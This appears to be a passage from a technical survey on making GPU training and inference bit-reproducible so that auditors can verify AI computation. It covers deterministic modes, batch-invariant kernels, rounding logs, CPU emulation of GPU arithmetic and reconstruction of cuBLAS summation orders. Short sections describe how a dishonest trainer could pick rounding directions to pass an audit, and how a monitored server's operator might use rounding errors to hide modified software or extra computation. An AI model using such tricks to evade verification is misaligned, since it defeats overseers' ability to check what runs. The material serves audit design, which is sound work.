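Most trainers rely on existing libraries. Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models on many GPUs, has a deterministic mode. NVIDIA presented this mode in October 2026 in *Scale Bitwise-Deterministic Pretraining with NVIDIA Megatron Core* (Aithal, Harper and colleagues). The mode guarantees identical results only if the parallelism layout, among other things, stays fixed (Xin, 2026, *MoE Pretraining*).

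The documentation for vime, a reinforcement learning framework that uses Megatron, lists the settings for a reproducible run:

- `--deterministic-mode` turns on Megatron's own deterministic mode.
- `NCCL_ALGO=Ring` makes NVIDIA's communication library use a ring.
- `NVTE_ALLOW_NONDETERMINISTIC_ALGO=0` rules out nondeterministic algorithms in Transformer Engine, NVIDIA's library of model layers.
- `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8` fixes the scratch memory available to cuBLAS, which can otherwise affect how it computes a product.

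Users must also uninstall FlashAttention-3. The trainer has to make all these choices before the run starts. If the trainer used FlashAttention-3 with atomic additions in no fixed order, an auditor who uninstalls it will get a repeatable result, but it may not match the trainer's.

Xin measured the effect of changing the layout on small mixture-of-experts models, mostly with 25 million parameters, trained in FP32 on CPUs and FP16 on a GPU. Two runs with the same layout were bit-identical. With a different layout, 92% of the decisions about which experts process a token differed by the end of training. The models' top predictions agreed on 69% of tokens, compared with 66% for models trained from different random seeds, and their losses were within the range of losses from different seeds.

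Mixture-of-experts models amplify rounding differences because they route tokens to experts by score. When two experts' scores are nearly tied, a difference in the last bits can send a token to the other expert, so its gradient updates different weights. Almost all the routing decisions that changed early in training were near-ties. In FP32, a dense model of the same active size, which has no routing, ended 0.12 times as far from its reference run as a run with a new seed would, compared with 0.80 times for the mixture-of-experts model.

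Large runs sometimes change layout partway through, for example when a machine fails and the job resumes on fewer GPUs. Xin found that switching the layout after 10% of training changed the final model substantially, while switching after 84% barely changed it. Even a small difference in the final model fails a bit-exact audit, so the trainer needs to record the layout used in each part of the run.

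PyTorch's deterministic mode works on individual operations. According to Yang and colleagues, it replaces nondeterministic operators with deterministic ones and raises an error where none exists. PyTorch's limits on reproducibility across releases and platforms still apply, and Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, notes that they generally rule out matching CPU results to GPU results. Determinism is separate from seeding. AMD's guide treats fixed seeds as a first level with little overhead and bitwise-deterministic kernels as a second.

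PyTorch's deterministic mode can miss a source of variation. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recency Is the Wrong Axis*, ran language models in BF16 on NVIDIA's GH200. When they repeated a run within the same process, only 30% of the output positions matched bit for bit, and deterministic mode did not help. They traced the problem to the attention function in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations. After they disabled that function, every position matched, even across processes and machines, and the models ran no slower.

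The finding concerns text generation rather than training, and Lu and colleagues limit it to the GH200 systems they tested. It still shows that a run without error messages can be nondeterministic, because PyTorch can replace or reject only operations that it recognizes as nondeterministic.

A trainer can test for such problems by repeating steps and comparing state hashes, but rare ones take many repetitions to find. If a fault changes the bits in one step in 1,000, ten repeated steps will all match 99% of the time. The trainer would have to repeat about 3,000 steps for a 95% chance of seeing a mismatch.

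### Batch invariance

A deterministic kernel can still give a token different results in different batches, as in Rhyner and colleagues' test with 32 questions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traced much of the variation in chatbot answers to this effect. A server processes each request together with whatever others have arrived, and how its kernels split their sums depends on the batch size.

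Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, a property called batch invariance. Yang and colleagues report that this approach lowers matrix-multiplication throughput by about 20% compared with cuBLAS.

A system can use several kernels and remain batch-invariant if they all add in the same order. When DeepSeek-V4 generates text, one attention kernel handles each sequence on a single multiprocessor. When too few sequences remain to fill the GPU, another kernel spreads each one over several multiprocessors but adds in the same order as the first. DeepSeek calls the overhead negligible.

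An auditor with less memory than the trainer could use batch-invariant kernels to process the batch in smaller pieces and still get the same activations. A weight's gradient is harder to reproduce because it is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, and making each token's result independent of the batch does not determine how that sum is split. These kernels also do not cover sums across GPUs. When Zhu and colleagues used them but changed the number of GPUs sharing each matrix from four to two, the token probabilities still differed by 98.3% as much as they did between unmodified training and inference programs.

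### Unimatch

Zhu and colleagues built a system, Unimatch, to remove this dependence on the layout in reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another computes the probabilities of the same tokens for training. The two programs run fastest in different layouts, but the training method assumes that their probabilities agree.

A simple way to make both programs' results match is to have them add in one fixed order, for instance along a binary tree in which each GPU's share is a branch. But this rules out many ways of dividing the work. Unimatch instead lets each program keep its own layout and uses two techniques to prevent the layout from affecting the result.

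Where possible, Unimatch avoids splitting the sum. Output j of a matrix product is the sum of xₖ · wₖⱼ over k. If two GPUs each take half the values of k, they must add their partial sums. If each takes half the values of j instead, it computes complete outputs, and joining them requires no addition. This needs more communication because every GPU needs all the inputs, but Unimatch sends finished results while the GPU computes the next ones.

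Where a sum must be split, Unimatch converts the terms to integers, which add up to the same total in any order. In attention, it groups the keys into fixed blocks of 128, computes each block in floating point and combines the results as 64-bit integers. All GPUs must use the same scale. The scale normally depends on the largest attention score, which can't be determined until every key has been processed. Unimatch instead uses the largest score in the query's own block, and handles the rare blocks with much larger scores separately. It combines the experts' outputs as 32-bit integers, using a scale calculated before the token leaves its GPU.

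In operator tests of Unimatch on a 30-billion-parameter model, all 4,521 pairs of configurations gave identical bits. Over 300 steps of reinforcement learning with Unimatch, the generating and training programs used different layouts, and their results matched on all 16.6 billion tokens. With the unmodified programs, results differed on 88.2% of tokens and training collapsed, with accuracy on a mathematics test falling from 34.3% to 2.2%. The Unimatch run reached 36.7%. Each result comes from a single run.

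| Cost of Unimatch | Relative to the unmodified programs |
|---|---|
| Time for a whole reinforcement learning step | 0.98–1.04 times |
| Backward pass of split matrix layers | 1.23–1.26 times |
| Data sent between GPUs for those layers | 2.00–2.30 times |
| Peak memory of the training program, in one long step | 1.21–1.34 times |

Zhu and colleagues found that fixing the order could reduce training throughput by up to 91%, but they measured this on a system whose generating program could not divide the model among GPUs. DeepSeek designed its kernels for its own models and layouts, so the result does not contradict its claim of minimal overhead.

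Unimatch guarantees the same bits only in the forward pass, which is all its purpose requires. In the backward pass, it makes some gradients independent of the layout, including those that pass through the experts. But it keeps FlashAttention-3's backward kernel, so the attention gradients still depend on how the GPUs divide long sequences. An auditor using another layout could reproduce every token's probability and still get different weights after the update. Rhyner and colleagues cover the whole step by making the sums in both passes independent of order. Unimatch also requires GPUs that return the same bits for each instruction, so it does not replace the fixed-order arithmetic that Donaghy and colleagues use across different chips.

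Some differences between layouts come from the training rules rather than from rounding. Mixture-of-experts programs often measure how evenly tokens are spread among the experts, or limit how many tokens an expert accepts, separately on each machine. Changing the number of machines then changes the rule. In Xin's experiments, applying such rules per machine made the early difference between models about 400 times larger than changing the layout alone did. Exact addition cannot remove this difference, so either the trainer has to apply these rules to the whole batch or the auditor has to reproduce the original division of the batch among machines.

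## Recording the trainer's rounding choices

An auditor whose GPU model differs from the trainer's cannot rely on deterministic kernels alone. One alternative is to compute in a wide format and round to a narrower one, hoping that rounding removes the differences between the two GPUs' results. Srivastava and colleagues were the first to test this idea directly, in a paper submitted in March 2024. Rounding alone failed because the two GPUs' results for some values fell on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. The method worked once the trainer recorded which way it had rounded and the auditor copied those choices.

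The alternatives at the time had serious weaknesses. In a 2021 scheme called proof of learning, the trainer saves its weights frequently and the auditor accepts retrained weights that are close enough to the saved ones. Other researchers had shown that a trainer could forge such a record. Cryptographic proofs do not need a tolerance, but one took 22 minutes to cover a single training step of a small image classifier, a task that took Srivastava and colleagues 6 seconds.

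### How the method works

Both parties do their arithmetic in FP64, a 64-bit format with 52 stored fraction bits, and round to FP32 after every layer:

1. The trainer computes a layer's output in FP64.
2. For each number in the output, the trainer writes "up", "down" or "ignore" to a log.
3. The trainer rounds each number to the nearest FP32 value and passes it to the next layer.
4. In the audit, the auditor computes the same layer in FP64 on a different GPU and also rounds to nearest, except where the log gives the opposite direction. There the auditor rounds the trainer's way.
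5. Both parties do the same with the gradients that pass between layers in the backward pass.

At regular intervals, each party converts its weights to FP32 and hashes them, and the auditor compares the hashes.

For example, the rounding boundary between 1 and the next FP32 number, 1 + 2⁻²³, is 1 + 2⁻²⁴. Suppose the trainer's GPU returns 1 + 2⁻²⁴ − 2⁻⁵⁰. The trainer rounds this to 1 and records "down". The auditor's GPU returns 1 + 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻⁵⁰, which would normally round up to 1 + 2⁻²³. Because the log entry is "down", the auditor rounds to 1 instead, and both parties start the next layer from the same number.

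### When the auditor must ignore the log

Copying the trainer's rounding direction for every value would create new errors. Suppose the trainer gets 1 + 2⁻⁵⁰ and the auditor gets 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰. Both values round to 1, but the trainer rounds down and the auditor rounds up. An auditor who copied "down" would get 1 − 2⁻²⁴, the next FP32 number below 1. The trainer therefore has to write "ignore" for values close to an FP32 number and record a direction only for values close to a rounding boundary.

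A threshold τ separates the two cases. If u is the gap between FP32 numbers at the size of x, the trainer records a direction when

|x − round(x)| > τu

This distance is 0 at an FP32 number and u/2 at a boundary, so τ lies between 0 and ½. If the two GPUs' results never differ by more than δu, the procedure works as long as

δ < τ and δ < ½ − τ

When the trainer records a direction, the first condition keeps the auditor's value on the same side of the FP32 number as the trainer's. The second ensures that the trainer records a direction whenever the two values might be on opposite sides of the rounding boundary. Setting τ to ¼ allows the largest difference between the two values, a quarter of an FP32 step.

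The paper's looser condition, that the difference be smaller than both one step and 2τ, is not quite enough. With τ = 0.3, a trainer whose value is 0.31 steps above an FP32 number records "down". If the auditor's value is 0.1 steps below that number, the auditor rounds down to the wrong neighbour, although the difference of 0.41 steps is within the paper's limit. Most differences in the experiments were far too small for this to matter.

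A higher threshold produces more "ignore" entries, which makes the log easier to compress. To find the highest usable threshold for an operation, Srivastava and colleagues ran the operation on pairs of GPUs with many random inputs and collected the outputs that rounded differently. They then searched for the largest τ that would have recorded a direction for all of those outputs.

| Operation | τ | Share of outputs with a recorded direction, if evenly spread |
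|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 0.305 | 39% |
| Linear layer | 0.465 | 7% |
| Batch or layer normalization | 0.499 | 0.2% |

These thresholds come from observed differences rather than a proven limit. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), which proposes fixing the order of operations instead, objects that nothing guarantees the differences will stay within the extra bits. If a later input produces a larger difference than any in the sample, the log can miss a crossing, which makes an honest trainer fail the audit.

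### The experiments

Srivastava and colleagues tested two models on every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, the Titan Xp and the RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with 64 images per batch. They also fine-tuned a 117-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 on Shakespeare for one epoch, with 512 tokens per batch.

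All runs used the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type of GPU were identical, but ordinary FP32 runs on different types diverged. Computing in FP64 and rounding to FP32 did not prevent this. When the auditor also followed the log, the weights matched throughout training for both models and every pair of GPUs.

The random numbers needed a separate fix. With the same seed, PyTorch's generator produced identical values on five types of GPU only for tensors of up to 40,960 elements. One older GPU's values differed at 40,961 elements, and the RTX 2080 Ti's at 69,633. Srivastava and colleagues therefore built large dropout masks from pieces of at most 40,960 elements.

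The auditor had to change only about 25 roundings per step for ResNet-50 and 21 for GPT-2. The paper reports this as one in 50 million and one in 11 million logged values, respectively. Rates calculated from the log sizes are somewhat higher, about one in 18 million and one in 4.4 million. Still, with more than 20 such roundings expected per step, an auditor without the log has almost no chance of reproducing even one step exactly.

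Srivastava and colleagues also tried rounding more coarsely, to FP32 numbers whose last few fraction bits are zero. Each additional zero bit doubles the distance between rounding boundaries, so it should halve the number of corrections.

| Fraction bits kept | ResNet-50, measured | ResNet-50, if halved each time | GPT-2, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 (FP32) | 25 | 25 | 21 |
| 22 | 12 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
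| 21 | 5 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| 19 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 18 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 17 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Rounding away five more bits removed all the corrections. Rounding away six did too, and barely changed the test loss. The log may still be necessary with rounding this coarse, because an average of zero over a sample of steps cannot rule out rare crossings. The ResNet-50 run had about 78,000 steps, so even one crossing per 1,000 steps would cause 78 mismatches. The first four ResNet-50 counts follow the halving rule closely, which supports the d/65,536 estimate for BF16, because the estimate rests on the same reasoning.

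### What the log costs

A log entry has three possible values, and five entries have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, which fit into one byte.

| Log size per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| One entry per byte | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Five entries per byte | 105 MB | 22 MB |
| The same, after zip compression | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| The same, with six more bits rounded away | 91 MB | 18 MB |

At 96 MB per step, the full ResNet-50 run would produce about 7.5 TB of logs. For GPT-2, proof of learning would have stored 2.78 GB per step, about 140 times as much as the log. The auditor needs only 20 to 25 of the log entries, but the trainer cannot tell in advance which ones. Compression helped surprisingly little, but a better encoding could probably make the files much smaller, since 93% of the entries for linear layers should be "ignore" with the threshold used for those layers.

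The log also omits some weight gradients. At one byte per entry, GPT-2's log has about 92 million entries per step, but the model has 117 million weights. Small differences in the unlogged gradients can therefore remain in the FP64 weights. Converting the weights to FP32 before hashing hides nearly all of these differences, so matching hashes do not show that the full training state matches.

| Time per step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
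|---|---|---|
| Without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor | 31 s | 13.5 s |

The prototype slows the trainer by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and the auditor by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. These figures probably understate the full slowdown. The paper describes the baseline only as leaving out rounding and disk access, which suggests that it also ran in FP64. All three GPUs do FP64 arithmetic at 1/32 of their FP32 speed or less, so a trainer who would otherwise use FP32 would face a much larger slowdown.

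Later papers have criticized the size of the log. Arun and colleagues cite 18 MB per step for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, but the experiment used the 117-million-parameter version. The number of parameters is also the wrong measure, because the size of the log depends on the number of layer outputs, which grows with the number of tokens in the batch.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, describe a system that accepts small differences in gradients instead of requiring identical bits. They calculated that, for a million steps of fine-tuning part of a 4-billion-parameter model, rounding logs would need about 1,149 times as much storage as OVIG and 4.75 times the verification overhead. Most of the storage advantage seems to come from saving evidence only every 2,000 steps. OVIG would need 90.6 TiB if it saved evidence at every step, while the logs would need about 52 TiB, assuming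 the storage ratio refers to the 2,000-step setting.

### From FP64 and FP32 to FP32 and BF16

BF16 training also computes in a wide format and rounds to a narrow one, but with far fewer spare bits. One FP32 step contains 2²⁹ FP64 steps, while one BF16 step contains only 2¹⁶ FP32 steps. If the two GPUs' totals differ by the same number of accumulator steps in both cases, boundary crossings are 2¹³ = 8,192 times as common in BF16.

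The measured corrections give an estimate of that number. ResNet-50's rate of one crossing in 18 million outputs implies an average difference of about 30 FP64 steps, and GPT-2's rate of one in 4.4 million implies about 120. The table uses a difference of 30 steps for the earlier example of a layer with 33.5 million outputs.

| | FP64 rounded to FP32 | FP32 rounded to BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulator steps between boundaries | 536,870,912 | 65,536 |
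| Chance of a crossing | 1 in 18 million | 1 in 2,200 |
| Expected crossings in the layer | 2 | 15,000 |
| Largest difference a log can correct, in accumulator steps | 134 million | 16,384 |
| Size of one correction just above 1 | 0.00000012 | 0.0078 |

For the two models in the experiments, the auditor would make roughly 170,000 to 200,000 corrections per step instead of 20 to 25. The true number could be higher, because matrix units truncate low bits as well as adding in different orders. It could also be lower, because products of BF16 numbers need fewer bits than an FP32 accumulator holds, but rounding alone would still fail almost immediately.

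In its original form, the log has one entry per output, whether or not the auditor needs it, so its size does not depend on the number of crossings. Each entry takes 1.6 bits, a tenth of the size of a BF16 output, so the log for the example layer takes 6.7 MB. The GPT-2 experiment logged about 180,000 entries per token. A model of that size, trained with a batch of 4 million tokens, would produce about 144 GB of logs per step.

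A trainer could instead list only the outputs near a boundary. If it listed every output within 80 FP32 steps of one, a distance based on the larger differences that Cooper and colleagues measured, the list would cover 160 of every 65,536 FP32 values, or about 82,000 outputs in the example layer. Each entry needs 25 bits for the output's position and one for the rounding direction, so the list would take about 270 KB, a twenty-fifth of the size of the full log. The list would be much shorter with FP64 rounded to FP32, where the same rule would select about ten outputs.

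Such a list would miss some crossings, because sums whose terms nearly cancel can differ by much more than 80 steps. The convolution threshold of 0.305 implies that at least one pair of results differed by 0.195 of an FP32 step, or about 100 million FP64 steps, probably because of cancellation. A difference of 100 million FP32 steps would span about 1,600 BF16 steps. Recording a choice between two neighbouring BF16 numbers could not correct a difference that large, so the trainer would have to send the value itself.

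The hardware does not round the optimizer's FP32 averages or any FP32 master weights from a wider format, so there is no rounding direction to record for them. Both parties could compute them in FP64 and log the rounding to FP32, but also using FP64 for the matrix products would lose most of the speed that trainers choose BF16 for.

The experiments also avoided the differences between chips' matrix units, because they used FP64 arithmetic, which on the three GPUs follows IEEE 754 and does not use those units. The results therefore differed mainly because of the order of operations. Fuadi and colleagues tested a BF16 kernel that added its tiles in the same order on NVIDIA's A100 and AMD's MI210, and 15,211 of 15,552 FP32 outputs still differed. A log for BF16 training would have to account for these differences too. Srivastava and colleagues leave training across several GPUs for future work.

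### A trainer who chooses the roundings

The auditor follows the trainer's log, so a dishonest trainer might choose rounding directions for its own benefit. Srivastava and colleagues consider a trainer that knows which GPU the auditor will use. If n of the auditor's values lie close enough to a rounding boundary, the trainer can choose among up to 2ⁿ combinations of roundings, each of which could produce a slightly different model that passes the audit.

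They reply that each of these models still results from the declared data and settings, so the trainer cannot insert an arbitrary backdoor this way. The trainer also has few roundings to choose from. Finally, they compared pairs of models trained on different GPUs with pairs trained on differently ordered data. Pairs trained on different GPUs had an average distance of 1.1 between weights and 0.26 between outputs, compared with 133 and 5.3 for pairs trained on different data orders. They argue that a client who would accept any data order is unlikely to object to a model that differs only in its roundings.

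This is reasonable for FP32 but does not settle the question, as the paper acknowledges. Twenty-five choices per step add up to about 2 million over the ResNet-50 run. The comparison with data order also measures how far models diverge by accident, whereas a dishonest trainer would choose the roundings deliberately.

The auditing procedure also appears to give the trainer more freedom than the security argument assumes. The security argument relies on the auditor copying a direction only when both parties' values are near a rounding boundary. In the published procedure, however, only the trainer applies the threshold, and the auditor follows any recorded direction without checking its own value. An auditor can fix this by rejecting corrections to values that are not near a boundary. Counting corrections would also help, because a step that needs thousands instead of about 25 would be suspicious.

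These defences are weaker in BF16. An honest run would already need hundreds of thousands of corrections per step, which makes extra ones harder to notice, and each correction changes a value 65,536 times as much as in FP32. Cankaya raises a related concern about AI systems in general, that the operator of a monitored server may be able to use rounding errors to hide modified software or additional computation if an auditor cannot verify those errors.

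Later systems mostly replace the log instead of extending it. *Hawkeye*, two of whose authors also worked on the log, identifies storage as the log's drawback and instead has the auditor simulate the trainer's GPU. Rhyner and colleagues check which sums are already exact and recompute the rest exactly, so the trainer has no rounding choices to record.

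## Recomputing a GPU's result on different hardware

An auditor who can compute exactly what the trainer's GPU computed doesn't need a log of rounding choices. The trainer runs its usual kernels, and the auditor's software reproduces their arithmetic on whatever machine is available. *Hawkeye* does this for single matrix products. In June 2026, Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did it for the whole forward pass of a language model. Cankaya's aim was to let the parties to an international AI agreement check what runs on monitored chips.

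### Random and configuration-dependent results

An auditor can reproduce a GPU's result exactly only if the result depends on things the auditor can know. Atomic additions break this condition because their order depends on timing that nobody records. Most other variation comes from the configuration. A different batch size or library version leads to a different kernel, but each kernel always returns the same bits for the same inputs. For example, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two 2,048 × 2,048 BF16 matrices 1,000 times and got identical bits each time.

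Cankaya ran models from five families on rented NVIDIA GPUs, using two common inference programs without turning on any deterministic settings. When the chip model, software, number format, layout and batch size stayed the same, repeated runs agreed exactly, even on different physical cards. Some models with weights compressed to integers were exceptions, which Cankaya traced to kernels that used atomic additions while unpacking the weights. These findings should not be generalized too far, because Lu and colleagues found an attention function that gave varying results on the GH200. That function belongs to a closed library, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether it uses atomic additions.

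In an FP16 test across different chips, the H100 and H200 agreed exactly. The distance between the models' internal values was 0.526 for the A100 and H100, and almost as large, 0.450, for the A100 and L40S. The matrix units of the A100 and L40S follow the same rules, so the difference between these two chips must come from the choice of kernels or from other functions, such as exponentials. An auditor who copied only the matrix unit would not reproduce these effects.

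Cankaya concludes that an auditor can reproduce inference without atomic additions if the operator records five things:

- the chip model, which determines the arithmetic of the matrix unit and the special functions
- the exact weights, in the format in which the model ran
- the parallelism layout, separately for reading prompts and for generating text
- the versions of the GPU software, PyTorch and the attention library, plus any custom kernels
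- the batch size at every forward pass

Recording the last item, the batch size, takes one integer per pass, although an operator who mixes prompts and generation in one batch must also record the length and status of each sequence. With batch-invariant kernels, the operator doesn't need to record the batch size, but an inspector also can't infer it from the output. Cankaya points out that an inspector might instead want kernels whose rounding depends on whatever the operator has to declare.

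Rerunning the work on another chip without reproducing the original chip's arithmetic is a much weaker check. Cankaya compared the effect of changing a setting with the effect of switching between an A100 and an H100. When the models processed prompts, changing the attention implementation had 10.5 times the effect of changing the chip, so an auditor could detect it. Changing the batch size had only 1.08 times the effect, so the hardware difference would hide it.

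### Emulating a forward pass on a CPU

Cankaya's emulator, written in C and Python, runs entirely on a CPU. For each matrix instruction, it aligns, truncates and adds the products by the GPU's rules. It also follows the kernel's instruction order, because the running total affects how many low bits the next products lose. On an A100, if successive groups of products add up to 1, 2⁻²⁴ and −1, the small term is lost and the result is 0, whereas the order 1, −1, 2⁻²⁴ gives 2⁻²⁴.

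Some kernels start from a nonzero total. FlashAttention-2, for example, carries its output from one block of keys to the next, so the emulator has to start each block with the exact total left by the previous one.

A GPU computes exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots in separate circuits, whose results can be up to 2 ulps from the correctly rounded ones. Cankaya ran these circuits on every possible input and saved the outputs. The table for the exponential takes 4 GB, about one byte for each of the 2³² inputs, which suggests that it stores small corrections instead of full 32-bit results.

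The compiler also changes the arithmetic. In normalization layers, it replaces a division with multiplication by a reciprocal. On a machine that keeps three significant decimal digits, 9 / 9 is 1, but 9 × 0.111 is 0.999. Elsewhere, the compiler fuses a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds only once. On the same machine, 1.01 × 1.01 rounds to 1.02, so subtracting 1.02 gives 0, whereas the fused operation gives 0.0001. The emulator reproduces these changes and the order in which PyTorch's normalization kernel adds numbers, an order that differs between PyTorch versions.

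Finally, the emulator rounds to BF16 wherever the GPU writes a BF16 value to memory. In a normalization layer, for example, the GPU normalizes in FP32, rounds to BF16, then multiplies by the layer's weights. An auditor who rounded only after multiplying would get different bits.

Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model with 36 layers. Most tests covered a single block, either attention or the feed-forward block that follows it. The reference results came from a GPU running either CUTLASS (NVIDIA's open library of matrix kernels) or cuBLAS (the closed library that PyTorch normally uses).

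| What the emulator reproduced | GPU | Tokens | Differing BF16 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, CUTLASS | A100, L40, L40S, H100 | Up to 8,000 | None |
| Attention block | A100 | 4,000 | None of 71 million |
| Whole model | A100 | 32 and 250 | None |
| cuBLAS kernels | A100, L40S | 100 to 4,000 | None |
| cuBLAS kernels | H100 | 250 to 4,000 | None |
| cuBLAS kernels | H100 | 100 | 37.9% in one matrix product |

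The FP32 accumulators matched too, so BF16 rounding was not hiding errors. The emulator also has rules for Blackwell chips, but Cankaya reports no results for them.

To emulate cuBLAS, Cankaya first had to find out which kernel it uses for each matrix size. The library can report this, so Cankaya built a catalogue for each chip and assigned every kernel in it to one of four summation orders. The H100's failure at 100 tokens comes from a proprietary kernel family, nvjet, that fits none of these orders. cuBLAS sometimes uses nvjet for sequences shorter than about 250 tokens.

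Errors are large when the recomputation doesn't use the right order. On an L40 at 8,000 tokens, CUTLASS and cuBLAS computed one product from identical inputs, and 37.6% of their BF16 outputs differed. Reordering an FP32 sum would normally change only about one output in thousands. If cuBLAS split the sum in two and rounded each part to BF16, the combined rounding error would average about a third of a BF16 ulp and change about a third of the outputs. This is the likely explanation, since PyTorch permits such rounding by default.

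### Reconstructing cuBLAS

Yang and colleagues worked out the summation order of cuBLAS in more detail, including for nvjet kernels. They describe each matrix product with a short record of everything in the software that affects the bits of the result, leaving out whatever affects only speed.

| What the record contains | Why it changes the bits |
|---|---|
| Number of products per matrix instruction | Sets how many products share one rounding |
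| How an instruction's result joins the running total | Uses either one rounding or two |
| Position of a short step, first or last | Changes which products share a rounding when the length is not a multiple of the step |
| Where the sum splits into parts | Decides which products meet in the same partial sum |
| Whether a part is one continuous stretch or every nth tile | The same |
| Formats in which the parts are stored and merged | Decides whether partial sums round to BF16 |

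The record leaves out the size of the output tiles. Every output has its own accumulator, so changing their size moves work between threads without changing any sum.

cuBLAS reports which algorithm it would use, but not all these details. Yang and colleagues found the rest by placing three numbers in an otherwise empty row: 1,024, −1,024 and 2⁻¹⁵. The small number disappears if the kernel adds it to 1,024 before the large ones cancel, and survives if they cancel first.

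In one test on a GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, the sum had 576 terms. They put the small number at position 0 and moved the large pair along the row:

1. With 1,024 at any position from 1 to 191 and −1,024 just after it, the result was 0. The 1,024 was in the same part of the sum as the small number and absorbed it.
2. From position 192, the small number survived, because the pair cancelled within a later part.
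3. At position 383 alone, the result was 0 again. The two large numbers were in different parts, so they met only when the kernel merged the parts, and the small number was lost.

The kernel therefore splits the sum into three parts of 192 terms.

Testing every matrix size this way would take too long, but cuBLAS chooses from a limited number of algorithms. Yang and colleagues queried its selection rule 8.25 million times for one family of kernels to find every possible choice. They built a table for each chip and major version of the library, and wrote kernels in the open language Triton that follow the tables.

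On the GB300, Yang and colleagues compared these kernels with cuBLAS on 110,813 random FP16 matrix sizes, using ten sets of inputs for each. The results were identical for all but 60 sizes, and a bug in cuBLAS explains those. On the GB200 and H100, they tested more than 600,000 sizes per chip, and all matched except the 0.2% affected by the bug. They also report a 100% match for BF16, but their detailed counts are for FP16 and an 8-bit format.

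The bug occurs when cuBLAS divides a long sum among groups of threads. For a sum of 8,648 terms, nine groups each process 15 steps of 64 terms, for a total of 8,640, and no group adds the last eight. If every term is 1, cuBLAS returns 8,640 instead of 8,648.

An auditor who computed that product correctly would wrongly fail an honest trainer, so a faithful copy has to reproduce the bug as it occurs in the trainer's version of cuBLAS. On the GB300, cuBLAS 13.1 drops terms from this sum and 12.8.5 does not, but the reverse is true for a sum of 57,608 terms. PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication never uses the faulty algorithm, but software that calls cuBLAS directly can.

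The reconstruction runs on the same kinds of GPU as cuBLAS, so it doesn't by itself let an auditor use different hardware. To do that, the auditor would have to combine the reconstruction's summation orders with the matrix-unit rules of Khattak and Mikaitis or Xie and colleagues. This combination might fill the gap in Cankaya's emulator for short sequences on the H100, but nobody has reported trying it. Yang and colleagues did not test whether one record gives the same bits on different machines.

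A trainer could also use the open kernels in place of cuBLAS. They run at 56% to 93% of cuBLAS's speed on large matrix products. A kernel that also performs the operation after the product takes about 60% to 105% as long as cuBLAS followed by a separate kernel for that operation.

### Comparing compiled kernels

Yang and colleagues' checker compares two compiled kernels by reading their assembly code, without running them. For each output, it follows the instructions from the first load to the final store and builds a tree of the additions and other operations that produce the result.

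Swapping the two inputs of an addition never changes its result, so the checker sorts them into a standard order. It then reduces the tree to a short signature. The sums (a + b) + c and c + (b + a) get the same signature, and a + (b + c) gets a different one. If the checker does not recognize an instruction, it compares the instruction's text, which can make equal kernels look different but cannot make different kernels look equal.

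On the GB300, Yang and colleagues ran the checker on 51,152 compiled versions of 47 kernels. Every pair it marked as equal returned the same bytes in all their tests. A similar checker for AMD's CDNA3 chips passed the same test on 4,500 compiled versions.

Because the checker is cautious, it can fail to recognize equivalent versions, and how often this happens depends on the kernel. For one ordinary matrix product, it correctly identified all 6,304 versions as equivalent. For an attention kernel, it sorted 2,720 versions into 2,655 groups, although the hardware produced only 266 distinct results. An auditor could use the checker to confirm that a rebuilt or retuned matrix kernel still matches the trainer's, but for attention it would usually give no useful answer.

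Equal signatures also do not guarantee identical results on different chips. The checker treats a matrix instruction as a single operation, but an A100 and an H100 can return different results for the same instruction.

### What a training step adds

Cankaya's emulator covers inference only. A training step also has a backward pass, gradient sums across devices and an optimizer update, and no published emulator reproduces all of them.

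| Part of the step | Existing bit-exact models | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix instructions | NVIDIA from Volta to Blackwell, AMD from CDNA1 to CDNA3 | Newer chips |
| Forward pass | Cankaya's emulator for one dense model on NVIDIA GPUs | Mixture-of-experts models, AMD GPUs, the training loss |
| Backward matrix products | The instruction models and the cuBLAS tables | A test on real gradients |
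| Backward attention and normalization | Models of the individual instructions | The order of operations in each kernel |
| Gradient sums across devices | Ordinary additions, if their order is known | The order chosen by the communication library |
| Optimizer | Ordinary arithmetic and models of the special functions | The compiler's choices in each optimizer kernel |

Backward matrix products are probably the easiest part to add. The gradient of a weight is a sum over all the tokens on a device, so it can have far more terms than a sum in the forward pass, and cuBLAS may split it differently. Yang and colleagues tested sums of up to 300,000 terms, which covers most such cases.

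Attention is harder to recompute because its fastest backward kernels are random in Cankaya's sense. *FoldAttention* (2026), which presents a deterministic alternative, found that the usual nondeterministic kernels gave bit-identical results when rerun for at most 8% of the input sizes tested. No emulator can reproduce such a kernel, however accurately it models the chip. Cankaya notes that some normalization kernels also use atomic additions in the backward pass.

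The trainer therefore has to change some kernels. *FoldAttention* reports that the deterministic modes of FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 take 24% and 19% longer than their default modes. With the paper's own kernel, a whole training step of a 1-billion-parameter model comes within 0.5% of the time it takes with nondeterministic kernels. Once the order of operations is fixed, an auditor can in principle copy it.

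An auditor can reproduce sums across devices without modeling a matrix unit, but has to know the order of addition at each level: across the portions of the batch that one device processes in turn, across the devices in a server, and across servers. Donaghy and colleagues fixed all three orders. With an ordinary communication library, the auditor would first have to determine the order it had used.

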